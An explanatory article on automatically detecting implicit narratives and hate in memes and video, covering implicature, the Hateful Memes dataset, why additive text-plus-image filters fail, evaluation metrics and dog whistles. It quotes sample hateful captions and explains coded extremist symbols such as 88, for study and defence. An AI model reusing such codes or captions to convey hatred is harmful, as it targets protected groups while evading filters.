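# Detecting implicit narratives in generated images and video that contain no explicit claims

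## How images and words can carry a message that neither states

An implicit narrative is a story about people or events that an audience infers from how material is selected and arranged, although the material never states it. Detecting such stories automatically matters to social media platforms, which screen posts for hatred and falsehood, and to companies whose AI models generate images and video. Software can search a post for a slur, a swastika or a false sentence. Detection is much harder when the post contains nothing like these and the audience supplies the objectionable part from its own knowledge.

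*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives a mild example of a meme, a picture with a short text laid over it. The text "love the way you smell today" is a compliment on its own or over a photograph of roses. Over a photograph of a skunk it becomes an insult, although the photograph itself is harmless. The researchers, who worked at Facebook, invented this meme because they thought it distasteful to print real hate speech so prominently. They call it "mean". It is not hate speech, because it doesn't attack anyone for their religion or skin colour, but many memes that are hate speech have the same structure.

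### Claims, implicatures, narratives and hate

An explicit claim is a statement, spoken, written or shown, whose truth someone can check. *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), a survey of the field, gives "He voted against the first gulf war" as an example of a claim and "I think it's time to talk about the future" as an example of an opinion. But *AFaCTA* (2024), a paper on labelling claims with language models, counts an opinion as a factual claim if it explicitly presents a verifiable fact.

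A picture can work as a claim even when the words posted with it do not. For *MMMMM*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) collected posts from the platform X to which volunteers had attached corrections, known as Community Notes. The text of one post, "Are you awake yet?", contains nothing to fact-check. The image below it offers a "little science lesson" to the people at a global warming conference and shows an iceberg melting into the ocean. A volunteer responded to the image by pointing out that melting land ice is what contributes to sea level rise.

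Implicature is the philosopher H. P. Grice's term for what a speaker means beyond what the speaker says. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The other person replies that he is doing quite well, that he likes his colleagues, "and he hasn't been to prison yet". The last remark states only that the friend has not been to prison. The hearer infers the rest from the context, background knowledge and the assumption that the remark has some point. The speaker might mean that the friend is the type to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice allows that the list of possible explanations may be open, in which case what the speaker implies is indeterminate.

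A harder case is Grice's letter of reference for a candidate for a philosophy job, which praises only the man's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. Every sentence in it may be true, but by leaving out his philosophical ability, the letter implies that he is no good at philosophy. As Grice observes, what someone says may be true while what they imply is false, and a speaker can often cancel an implicature by adding a clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of a person who answers a party invitation with "I have to work". If she does have to work but knows she will be going, she has misled without lying. The entry also notes that Grice defined the term for things people say, which excludes questions and silences, though these can convey a good deal. A photograph of a skunk is not something said in his sense either, so the term covers pictures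 only by extension, though a viewer's reasoning is much the same as a hearer's.

An implicit narrative is larger than a single implicature. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann, 2026) starts from the bare report that a government bill proposes a tax cut. One broadcaster might follow the report with shopkeepers and new jobs, another with a school and a clinic that may lose money. Neither broadcaster need say anything false, but one audience would come away with a story about growth for all and the other with a story about a favour to the rich. The paper adopts a definition of narratives as "selective depictions of reality across at least two points", which fits this example well.

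Whether a narrative is implicit depends on the item that carries it. Fraile-Hernández and colleagues describe their task as detecting hidden narratives, and one of the datasets they use consists of tweets by diplomats. One tweet states that the United States, and not China, "takes a predatory world view", and annotators labelled it "The West is immoral, hostile and decadent". The narrative is hardly hidden in that tweet, but it would be hidden if a series of wordless clips told the same story.

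Implicit hate is hostility to a protected group conveyed without slurs, threats or open statements. The definition of hate speech in Kiela and colleagues can cover it, because it includes any "direct or indirect attack" on people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or disability, and counts dehumanising comparisons, statements of inferiority and calls for exclusion as attacks. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a difficult example, captioned "They look strong, sure, but born to lose me in the race." On its own, the caption is a runner's boast, but the picture beside it lets "race" also mean ethnicity, which makes the boast a racial insult. Other cases depend on a dog whistle, an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second meaning for part of the audience. Whether a message counts as hate speech can also depend on facts about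 the world. Under the definition of Kiela and colleagues, attacking a terrorist organisation is not hate speech, but equating such an organisation with an ethnic group is.

### Why fact-checking has nothing to test

Fact-checkers start from a claim. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, monitors news, politics and social media with tools that pick out checkable factual claims, then decides which to investigate, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026). Automated systems also start by detecting claims, and the 2021 survey stresses that every later component relies on the output of this step. The benchmark *VEX-Bench* (2026) instructs its judging model to rate an article's checkability from 1 to 5, reserving 1 for pure opinion and unverifiable rhetoric, which "present no verification task".

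Such a system would discard the skunk meme at the first step, because "Love the way you smell today" contains no claim that a database could confirm or refute, and the photograph really is of a skunk. The letter of reference does contain a checkable claim, but a checker would look up the attendance records, find them in order and pass the letter.

Fact-checkers also pursue statements that are true but misleading, as Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) point out in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. Their example is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers infer that the fight came first, and often that it led to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence misleads them, although it is literally compatible with the facts. A system that translates sentences into formal logic and tests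 them against known truths will let it through. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such formal methods, acknowledges this limit.

Chan and colleagues propose a way around it called claim expansion. A language model writes out the inferences that readers are likely to draw from a statement, and the system checks each one against the evidence. The statement's score falls as the share of unsupported inferences rises. They report no experiment testing the method. Volunteers on X already do something similar by hand. Borenstein and colleagues used a model to sort 26,979 posts with notes by how the image misleads. The largest group, more than 7,000 posts, had "slanted" images, which give a biased or exaggerated picture of the truth. But every post in that collection pairs its image with a claim, so the volunteers had a claim to start from.

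Claim expansion should help when the unstated part is a matter of fact, as with John and Marilyn. It helps much less with the skunk meme, because "you stink" would be just as unkind if evidence supported it. Nor can a knowledge base settle an insinuation that some group is inferior. When the list of possible inferences is open, the checker has to pick one, and the author can then deny having meant it. The hard part of the work is now the expansion step, where a model must already grasp what the item implies. Even then, a correction may not achieve much. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) attributes both the pull of narratives and their resistance to correction to emotion and identity rather than accuracy.

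### Three designs of filter

If nothing in an item is false, a filter has to judge its meaning. Sun and colleagues label each item's text alone, its image alone and the two combined, in that order, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If unkindness counts as harm, the skunk meme is 0,0 → 1, because only the combination is harmful, and the same caption over roses is 0,0 → 0. An item can also be 1,0 → 0, when its text would be hateful alone but the picture shows that the author is answering the hatred. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the scenes and sound of a video, where each component is harmless but some combination of two or more is harmful.

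The simplest filter checks the image and the text separately and flags the item if either one is flagged. It misses every 0,0 → 1 case, where each part is acceptable alone but the combination is not. Better text or image detectors do not help, because even a perfect detector would correctly find nothing wrong with either part.

A more forgiving design gives the text a score and the image a score, adds them, and flags the item if the sum exceeds a threshold. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call models of this form additive and write them as

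f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v),

where t is the text, v is the image, and each has its own scoring function. An additive filter can catch some harm by combination. Give the smell compliment a score of 1, the skunk 1 and the roses 0, and set the threshold at 1.5. Neither the caption nor the skunk reaches the threshold alone, the two together do, and the caption over roses does not. Kiela and colleagues also keep the skunk and change the text to "skunks have a very particular smell". Give that caption a 0 and the filter handles it as well.

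It breaks down when changing the caption reverses the image's effect. A second caption, "you smell nothing like this", is kind over the skunk but insulting over a rose.

| | Skunk | Rose |
|---|---|---|
| "love the way you smell today" | unkind | kind |
| "you smell nothing like this" | kind | unkind |

Let a and b be the scores of the first and second caption, s and r the scores of the skunk and the rose, and θ the threshold. The two unkind pairs must exceed the threshold:

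a + s > θ and b + r > θ.

The two kind pairs must not:

a + r ≤ θ and b + s ≤ θ.

Adding the first two inequalities gives a + b + s + r > 2θ, while adding the other two gives a + b + s + r ≤ 2θ. These contradict each other, so no choice of scores and threshold classifies all four memes correctly.

The proof holds however the scores are produced, so adding a text model's score to an image model's score fails no matter how good the two models are. Such a filter can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. For example, with a and r at 0, b and s at 1 and the threshold at 0.5, it flags both insults but also the friendly remark over the skunk.

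The remaining option is a filter that scores the image and caption jointly, so that the caption's effect depends on the picture. Hessel and Lee built an artificial test that requires joint scoring. They drew two random lists of numbers, one standing in for a text and one for an image, and tested whether models could tell if the two pointed in broadly the same direction, which can't be determined from either list alone. An additive model was correct 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two joint models reached 99.6% and 99.0%.

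A model that can score pairs jointly may still not do so. Hessel and Lee test for this by computing the closest additive imitation of a trained model. They run the model on every caption with every picture, including pairs nobody posted, and average the scores for each caption and each picture. The imitation's score for a pair is the caption's average plus the picture's average, minus the overall mean. Suppose a perfect joint filter gives the unkind memes in the table a 1 and the kind ones a 0. Every caption and every picture then averages ½, as does the whole table, so the imitation gives all four memes ½ and cannot tell them apart. On the artificial test, the imitations fell to roughly chance, as expected. On seven real tasks with images and text, mostly from social media, the imitation often did about as well as the original. Hessel and Lee leave open whether those tasks required little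 joint interpretation of image and text or the models of 2020 had not learned to do it.

Joint scoring is also not sufficient, because the filter needs the background fact that skunks stink. A system that passes the skunk meme as harmless may lack that fact, or it may have the fact and process the caption correctly but fail to connect the two. Adding more knowledge about skunks would fix only the first problem.

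### Measuring a filter

A filter that flags an image-and-text pair if either part is harmful would make many mistakes, even if it judged each part perfectly. Sun and colleagues report how often each of the eight label patterns occurs in H-VLI, their dataset of 5,569 pairs. Out of every 1,000 pairs, 358 are harmful, and 92 of those have two harmless parts. The filter catches the other 266, so its detection rate (the share of harmful pairs it flags) is 74%. Of the 642 harmless pairs, 283 contain a part that would be harmful alone, and the filter flags them all, so its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless pairs it flags) is 44%. Sun and colleagues deliberately included many awkward patterns, some with machine-written captions, so the percentages would be different for an ordinary social media feed.

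Most filters produce a score, and their owners choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering it catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. AUROC summarizes a filter's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Suppose two harmful memes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful meme scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

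On the four smell memes, every additive filter has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If the filter scores the skunk higher than the rose, the first insult scores higher than the first compliment, but the second insult scores lower than the second compliment by the same margin. The caption scores cancel in the same way. Additive filters do somewhat better on real memes. Kiela and colleagues averaged a text score and an image score, which is equivalent to adding them with the threshold halved, and got an AUROC of 0.693 on their test set, compared with 0.690 for the text score alone.

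Accuracy, the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly, is misleading when harmful items are rare. If 10 of 100 memes are harmful and a filter flags 8 memes, 4 of them harmful, it classifies 90 memes correctly, the same number as a filter that flags nothing. F1 distinguishes the two filters by combining precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 4 of 8) with recall (the detection rate, here 4 of 10). It is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 0.44 for the first filter. Its F1 for the harmless class is 0.95. Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, is about 0.69 for this filter and 0.47 for the one that flags nothing, whose F1 on harmful memes is zero.

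The gap can widen with more classes. Sun and colleagues asked models to sort items into six classes, five for kinds of hate and one for harmless material. A model that saw only the images was right 47.9% of the time and had a macro-F1 of 14.5 out of 100. Because 716 of the 1,178 test items were harmless, always answering "not hateful" would have given a macro-F1 of 12.6.

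## The Hateful Memes dataset and what its scores measured

In May 2020 Facebook's AI group, now called Meta AI, released Hateful Memes, a dataset of about 10,000 memes for testing whether software can judge a picture and its caption together. The group also announced $100,000 in prizes for the best detectors (Meta AI, 2020). Researchers still report scores on the dataset. The scores have risen a good deal since 2020, but they use three measures and several sets of memes. How well they reflect performance on real memes depends largely on how Facebook made the memes in the dataset.

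### From a million posts to 10,000 memes

Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and non-memes left 162,000. Annotators from an outside company kept only the memes in English and removed those with nudity, calls to violence and several other kinds of forbidden material. The researchers also excluded memes with slurs, since a slur is hateful even without a picture. About 46,000 candidates remained.

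The owners of the original pictures were unknown, so the researchers licensed stock photographs from Getty Images. For each meme, annotators searched for a photograph that would preserve its meaning, and they discarded the meme if they found none. Otherwise they laid the meme's original text over the new photograph.

Other annotators then rated the new memes for hate, after four hours of training and three pilot runs. Facebook's definition of hate speech includes mocking a hate crime but excludes insulting a celebrity, unless the insult concerns a protected characteristic. Three people rated each meme as 1 (definitely hateful), 2 (not sure) or 3 (definitely not hateful), although Kiela and colleagues also mention five ratings per meme. The majority decided the label. Experts settled serious disagreements, and the researchers dropped any meme on which the experts also disagreed.

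In the last step, annotators tried to make benign confounders of each hateful meme by changing only the image or only the text so that it was no longer hateful. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a pair from the dataset with the caption "the latest and greatest. a truck that comes with a dishwasher!" One picture makes the caption a joke about an appliance, while the other makes it equate a woman with a dishwasher. Trying to make confounders also helped show which part of a meme was hateful. If no new caption could make a meme harmless, the picture was hateful by itself, and if no new picture could, the caption probably was. When only one of the two was hateful by itself, it was nearly always the caption.

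The whole process took annotators an average of 27 minutes per finished meme, or about 4,500 hours for 10,000 memes. In a sample of 500 memes, the most common targets were race or ethnicity and religion. The most common attacks compared people to criminals such as terrorists, repeated negative stereotypes, or mocked hate crimes.

Facebook later added a second test set for the final phase of its competition, and researchers distinguish the two as "seen" and "unseen". Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, give the composition of each set:

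| Type of meme | Training | Seen test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful only in combination | 1,300 | 400 | 729 |
| Hateful in one half alone | 1,750 | 100 | 0 |
| Benign confounders | 3,200 | 400 | 597 |
| Benign confounders that fooled an earlier model | 0 | 0 | 674 |
| Other harmless memes | 2,250 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the seen test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined, 10% are hateful in the picture or caption alone, 20% are confounders with a new picture, 20% are confounders with a new caption, and 10% are other harmless memes. Researchers use a development set of 500 memes in the same proportions to compare versions of a model before the final test.

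### Why half a meme is not enough

A model that uses only captions must label a hateful meme and its harmless copy with a new picture the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. The seen test set contains 200 such copies. If each has its own hateful original in the set, no text-only model can exceed 80% accuracy. The set also contains 200 harmless copies with new captions, which limit a picture-only model to 80% under the same condition.

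In practice both did far worse. Kiela and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, on the captions alone. On the seen test set, it had an accuracy of 62.8% and the AUROC of 0.690 mentioned earlier. A standard image model reached 52.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. To get near 80%, the text model would have had to recognise hundreds of hateful memes from captions that are mostly harmless on their own. The image model had even less useful evidence, because hateful pictures are rare in the dataset.

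The best of the original models, a version of VisualBERT that processes words and image regions together, reached 69.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.754. (Competitors in 2020 quoted lower figures for it, 64.7% and 0.714.) Non-experts who had received the annotators' training reached 84.7% accuracy. Kiela and colleagues had separate annotators label ten batches of the test set, and accuracy on each batch was between 83% and 87%.

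The training data may have made matters worse. More than half of its hateful memes (1,750 of 3,050) are hateful in their text or picture alone, compared with a fifth of the hateful memes in the seen test set. A model can therefore learn a lot in training by reading captions and ignoring pictures, then lose much of that advantage in the test.

### The 2020 competition

Kiela and colleagues ran the competition as part of NeurIPS 2020, a machine learning conference. Meta AI counted more than 3,300 participants. DrivenData hosted the competition, and its *Hateful Memes* page lists 3,930 sign-ups for the first phase and 3,166 for the second, which decided the prizes. Entrants could submit only three sets of answers in the second phase, so they had little chance to tune their systems to the unseen test set by trial and error. AUROC determined the ranking.

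Ron Zhu won the competition with a score of 0.845. In *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain*, Zhu (2020) argues that the picture and caption often aren't enough to interpret a meme, because memes refer to news, celebrities and historical events. Zhu therefore first ran each picture through a Google service that matches images with names and topics on the web. Zhu then ran a classifier that predicts the race and gender of every visible face, since almost half of the hateful memes concerned race or ethnicity and a few thousand examples seemed too few for a model to learn to recognize these traits.

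Zhu then turned all these labels into extra words and tied each one to a part of the picture. The label "bowler hat", for instance, went with the region showing the hat. Zhu fed the picture, caption and labels to an extended version of VL-BERT, a model already trained on pictures and text. The labels helped this model and ERNIE-ViL, but either made little difference to two similar models or made them worse.

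Zhu also used UNITER, a model already trained to decide whether a caption matches a picture. Zhu kept the part of the model that makes this decision, relabelled "match" as "benign" and "no match" as "hateful", and then trained it on the memes. The final system combined the predictions of VL-BERT, UNITER, ERNIE-ViL and a fourth model, VILLA.

The other prize-winners also combined many models. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020) describes the third-place entry, which had an AUROC of 0.811 and an accuracy of 76.5%. Velioglu and Rose added 428 memes to the training data, most of them from another collection, which they relabelled by hand because they thought it was badly labelled. They then trained many versions of VisualBERT and combined the best 27 by majority vote. If the majority classified a meme as hateful, it received the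 highest of the 27 scores, and otherwise the lowest. Voting raised both accuracy and AUROC by about 2.5%.

Lippe and colleagues came fourth with 0.805. Their models did well on confounders with a new caption but badly on those where only the picture was new, so they showed the models the second kind three times as often in training. They also gave more weight to mistakes on hateful memes. Both changes were part of a system that outperformed plain UNITER, but their best models still relied too heavily on the text.

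Zhu's 0.845 is an AUROC on the unseen test set, while the human 84.7% is an accuracy on the seen one, so the two figures don show that software had caught up with people in 2020. Velioglu and Rose's 76.5% is an accuracy, but it also comes from the unseen set, where a filter that flags nothing is right about 64% of the time, compared with half the time on the seen set.

### Scores since then

Later systems raised the AUROC further. In *TRACE*, Koushik, Treharne and colleagues (2026) list 0.858 for Hate-CLIPper (2022), which adapts a model trained to match pictures with text, and 0.870 for RGCL (2023), which also looks up similar memes. The highest listed score is 0.892, for PaLI-X-VPD (2024), a 55-billion-parameter system with an accuracy of 80.8%. Koushik and colleagues do not state which test set these scores come from, so precise comparisons are risky.

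A high AUROC does not guarantee high accuracy. Hate-CLIPper's AUROC is well above that of Velioglu and Rose's entry, but its accuracy is slightly lower, at 75.6%. Koushik and colleagues leave AUROC out of their results partly because a deployed filter uses a single threshold. They also object that AUROC treats a missed hateful meme and a false alarm as equally serious, but accuracy does too, so this is a weaker reason to prefer accuracy.

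Their system, TRACE, reached an accuracy of 80.7% and a macro-F1 of 0.806 on the 1,000 memes of the seen test set. It works in stages:

- Two image models identify the objects in the picture and where they are.
- Multimodal models use this information to write longer captions that spell out how the picture and the text interact, including any cultural references.
- A small network scores these captions by how relevant they are to hate and picks one.
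- A further model classifies the meme from the picture and the chosen caption.

TRACE is about as accurate as PaLI-X-VPD at a small fraction of its size. Its accuracy is four percentage points below that of the human annotators on the same set.

All of these systems were trained on the dataset's own memes. General-purpose models can also attempt the task zero-shot, with only instructions. Koushik and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 74.1% of the seen test set correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 69.2%. Gemini caught 82% of the hateful memes but also flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Koushik and colleagues describe their F1 scores as macro-averaged, but the 0.756 they report for Gemini matches the F1 calculated from its precision and recall on the hateful class alone. On a balanced test set, its macro-F1 would be between 0.73 and 0.74.

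Saha and colleagues report a zero-shot macro-F1 of 71.7 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Six open models scored between 45.8 and 63.1. Asking GPT-5.5 to reason step by step lowered its score to 67.1, and asking it to begin by describing the picture and the text separately lowered it to 68.3. Saha and colleagues refer to the official test set, but they give its size as 500 memes, which is the size of the development set.

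These results don't show that GPT-5.5 is worse at this than the older Gemini model, because the memes and instructions were different. Saha and colleagues asked whether each meme was "harmful", which is a broader question than whether it was hateful under Facebook's definition. A cruel joke about a celebrity's looks might reasonably count as harmful and still be labeled "not hateful". Some of GPT-5.5's errors may therefore be reasonable answers to the broader question.

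Training results vary at least as much. Saha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, on the memes and their labels and got a macro-F1 of 60.4. When they also rewarded it for sound reasoning, the score rose to 78.5. They also trained RGCL on the dataset and got a macro-F1 of 58.8, although Koushik and colleagues list its accuracy as 78.8%. The different measures could explain part of that gap. On a balanced set, a filter that flags everything has an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of only 33, so a badly placed threshold can lower macro-F1 more than accuracy. Still, a difference of 20 points suggests that something else in the set-up differed.

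| System | Memes | Accuracy | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators, 2020 | Seen test | 84.7% | – | – |
| Captions only (BERT), 2020 | Seen test | 62.8% | 0.690 | – |
| VisualBERT, 2020 | Seen test | 69.5% | 0.754 | – |
| Velioglu and Rose, 2020 | Unseen test | 76.5% | 0.811 | – |
| Zhu, 2020 | Unseen test | – | 0.845 | – |
| PaLI-X-VPD, 2024 | Not stated | 80.8% | 0.892 | – |
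| Gemini 2.5 Flash, zero-shot | Seen test | 74.1% | – | about 0.74 |
| TRACE, 2026 | Seen test | 80.7% | – | 0.806 |
| GPT-5.5, zero-shot | 500 memes, probably development set | – | – | 0.717 |

### A pattern in the confounders

Das, Wahi and Li (2020), in *Detecting Hate Speech in multi-modal Memes*, noticed that when annotators replaced a hateful caption with a harmless one, in most cases they described the picture. They therefore used another model to caption each photograph and gave that caption to VisualBERT along with the meme. If it resembled the meme's own caption, the meme was probably harmless. Accuracy on the test set rose by 6.7% and AUROC by 3.6%.

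The comparison involves no knowledge of hate, though the system does have to work out what the photograph shows, so Das and colleagues are partly right to present it as a deeper understanding of the image. Zhu's method with UNITER uses the same pattern, because a meme whose text describes its picture is, in Zhu's words, "most probably benign". Reusing the matching part of the model raised AUROC on the development set from 0.765 to 0.778. Zhu also noticed that accuracy was high at the start of training, when the model had seen few memes.

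The pattern could improve scores by much more than that small gain suggests, because a model without Zhu's trick can also learn it from the training data. Imagine a filter that flags every meme except those whose caption describes the picture. If all 200 confounders with new captions in the seen test set had descriptive captions, and no other meme did, the filter would flag the other 800. It would be right about 500 hateful memes and 200 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 70%, slightly higher than VisualBERT's.

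Its AUROC is also 0.70. A random harmless meme has a descriptive caption 40% of the time, and the filter then ranks the hateful meme above it. The rest of the time the two tie, which counts as half:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.7.

Most, but not all, of the new captions are descriptive, so the true figures would be lower. If half were descriptive, accuracy and AUROC would both be 60%.

If the filter also recognised the 100 unrelated harmless memes, perhaps because their captions avoid sensitive subjects, its accuracy would rise to 80% at best. It still could not distinguish a hateful meme from a copy with the same caption and a new picture. TRACE's accuracy is 80.7%. This does not mean that TRACE works the same way, and Koushik and colleagues show a pair of confounders that it classifies correctly. But it could reach that score with a good deal of such guesswork. Finding out how much it guesses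 requires checking the pairs themselves, as later tests do by swapping one half of a meme and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

The confounders still defeat the crudest shortcuts. "Dishwasher" is among the most common words both in the memes that are hateful by combination and in the harmless copies with new pictures, so a filter that blocks the word gains little. The poor scores for captions alone and pictures alone confirm that the design works against such filters. Even the trick with descriptive captions requires a system to compare the caption with the picture. That trick doesn't help with the skunk meme from the previous section, because "love the way you smell today" describes neither a skunk nor a bunch of roses.

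The competition organisers also made the unseen test set harder by adding 674 confounders that VisualBERT had misclassified. That should have weakened the shortcuts VisualBERT relied on, though not necessarily those of other models. But every harmless meme in that set is a confounder of some kind. If many of them have descriptive captions, the pattern could raise scores even more there than in the seen set.

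### From these memes to real ones

Using stock photographs removes much of what makes memes difficult. A meme that depends on a specific cartoon frog or movie frame has no faithful stock replacement, so annotators following the rules would have discarded it. The dataset also supplies the caption as clean text, whereas a platform's software has to extract it from the image. Facebook also left out some of the most doubtful cases by discarding the memes that divided its experts.

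Even so, the labels are far from certain. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 68.4 out of 100. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, a kappa of 68.4 means they agreed about 84% of the time. Saha and colleagues cite earlier work that found inconsistent labels in the dataset, and suggest this as one reason why models they trained on it often did worse on other collections of memes. A system that scored 95% would probably have learned these annotators' habits in addition to something about hate.

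The dataset's harmless memes are also unusual. On a real platform, most harmless memes are ordinary jokes, and many jokes depend on a caption that does not describe its picture. A filter that had learned to associate such mismatches with hate would flag many of these jokes. Testing on Hateful Memes would hardly reveal this fault, because the seen test set contains only 100 harmless memes that are not confounders, and the unseen set contains none. The scores also do not show how a filter would perform where hateful memes are rare, since half of the seen test set is hateful.

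A high score is still good evidence that a system does more than search for offensive words, and that it can use a photograph to interpret a short English caption about familiar targets. That is real progress since 2020, when the best of Facebook's models were right about 69% of the time. A high score is weaker evidence about how a system handles memes with new references. Zhu points out that new memes appear every few days or weeks, and Saha and colleagues warn that trained models can memorise references that recur in both the training and the test data.

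The score doesn't show why a system missed a meme. Many memes in the dataset require what Saha and colleagues call "niche external knowledge", such as references to old television shows. Lippe and colleagues found that one of their best models failed to recognise Anne Frank, the Ku Klux Klan and wheelchair users. That model could not have correctly interpreted a joke about Anne Frank, however well it combined text with images. They added labels from an object detector, but the detector often missed guns and wheelchairs, and the labels did not improve the results.

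Other failures look more like an inability to connect the parts of a meme. Koushik and colleagues describe a meme with the text "things I love to hunt". Object labels helped a smaller model describe the picture better, but it still missed the racial stereotype, which was explicit in Gemini 2.5 Flash's output. TRACE missed a different meme, apparently because the guns in the picture were too small for its object detector. Looking up names and topics on the web, as Zhu did, supplies some of the missing knowledge. Zhu says this solves only half of the problem, because the system still needs information about the background of each person or thing and how they are related.

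## Coded words and symbols: what language models can decode

Software that recognises every object and word in a meme can still miss its meaning if one of them is a code. Neo-Nazis use the number 88 for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but on a sweatshirt it may be the year someone graduated. *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), an article by the philosopher Jennifer Saul, also gives an example without words. Nazis in Austria post pictures of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite food, on his birthday, and an Austrian policeman received a prison sentence for doing so. Such a picture may look like any other photograph of dinner, so neither a person nor a filter can identify its meaning without information about the custom and the date.

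How well language models handle codes depends on the task. They may have to explain a code that someone has already pointed out, decide whether a particular post uses an expression as a code or in its ordinary sense, or find a code that nobody has recorded. Researchers have hardly tested the last of these.

### How a dog whistle works

Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, divides dog whistles into overt and covert ones. An overt dog whistle carries a message that part of the audience consciously understands and the rest doesn't notice. In his 2003 State of the Union speech, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary political rhetoric, but fundamentalist Christians use the phrase for the power of Christ. They could take Bush to be talking about Christ, or just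 showing that he spoke their language. Even people who recognize a coded phrase may disagree about its meaning. When Saul presented the example in the United States, some Christians thought the first reading was exactly right, while others thought it would make the sentence heretical.

A covert dog whistle influences people who don't notice it. Saul's main example is a television advertisement from the 1988 presidential election that attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over Willie Horton, a convict who had committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was Black. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that voters who resented Black Americans became more likely to favour George H. W. Bush the more they were exposed to the advertisement, though their level of resentment did not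 change. The link began to weaken once Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist, which suggests that it worked best while viewers were unaware of its racial appeal.

Either kind can also be unintentional. The Horton advertisement ran only briefly in a small area, but news programmes repeatedly replayed it in reports on crime and negative campaigning. Saul sees no reason to think that most of these journalists wanted to stir up racial attitudes, yet they gave the advertisement most of its reach. Someone who shares a coded meme without understanding it also spreads its message, on a smaller scale. A filter should flag that post if its purpose is to catch bad effects, but not if its purpose is to catch bad intentions.

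Saul also describes a 2002 experiment in which Valentino and colleagues varied the pictures in a political advertisement but kept the narration the same. The narrator criticised wasteful government spending and a system that "only provides healthcare for some, while others go without". One version showed a Black mother and child receiving help during the first half of that sentence and a white mother holding her child during the second. Another kept the Black family but replaced the white family with medical files, and a third used only neutral pictures such as the Statue of Liberty. Viewers' racial resentment influenced their choice of candidate more after any of these versions than after a non-political advertisement. The version with the Black family and the medical files had the strongest effect. The neutral version had as much effect as the version with both families, so the words about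 spending were apparently enough by themselves. When the pictures contradicted the stereotype, for instance by showing Black families as the narrator praised hard-working ones, the relationship between racial resentment and candidate choice disappeared.

An overt code has a second meaning that a model could in principle write down, but the neutral version of the advertisement has none, so a detector would have to predict how viewers will react to it. The tests from 2025 and 2026 described below all concern overt codes, so good results on them are weak evidence that a model can detect the implicit message in advertisements like Horton's.

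### One signal, two audiences

Henderson and McCready (2018), in *How dogwhistles work*, define dog whistles as expressions that send one message to an outgroup and a second, often taboo or inflammatory, message to an ingroup. The *Introduction* to a journal's special issue on dog whistles summarises the theory they developed the following year. Everyone receives the literal message, while the target audience also learns something about who the speaker is, which they call a persona. They model this as a game in which listeners update their beliefs about the speaker by Bayes' rule. Leaving out the parts of the model that deal with what speakers and listeners want, the update is

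odds after hearing the phrase = odds before × (how often insiders use it ÷ how often others use it).

Suppose a listener knows that fundamentalists use the phrase "wonder-working power" 20 times as often as other people do. When they hear it, they multiply the odds that the speaker is a fundamentalist by 20. A listener who has never come across the phrase assumes that everyone uses it equally often, so hearing it doesn't change their estimate of the odds.

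The formula also shows why the same words may be innocent from another speaker. In an invented example, neo-Nazis are 20 times as likely as other people to put 88 in a username. On a forum where half the users are neo-Nazis, the odds that a user with 88 in their name is one are 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. On a platform where one user in 1,000 is a neo-Nazi, the probability is about 2%. A filter that flagged 88 as a neo-Nazi code without considering the speaker or the setting would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged on the second platform.

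### Plausible deniability

Saul and Drainville, in *Can't Unsee*, say that a speaker has plausible deniability when the audience doesn't know enough to hold the speaker accountable for some feature of what was said. A neo-Nazi with 88 in a username can claim to have been born in 1988, and the claim is plausible because many people were. Deniability depends on other people using the same symbol innocently. Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that deniability helps manipulative political speech spread and appear more acceptable.

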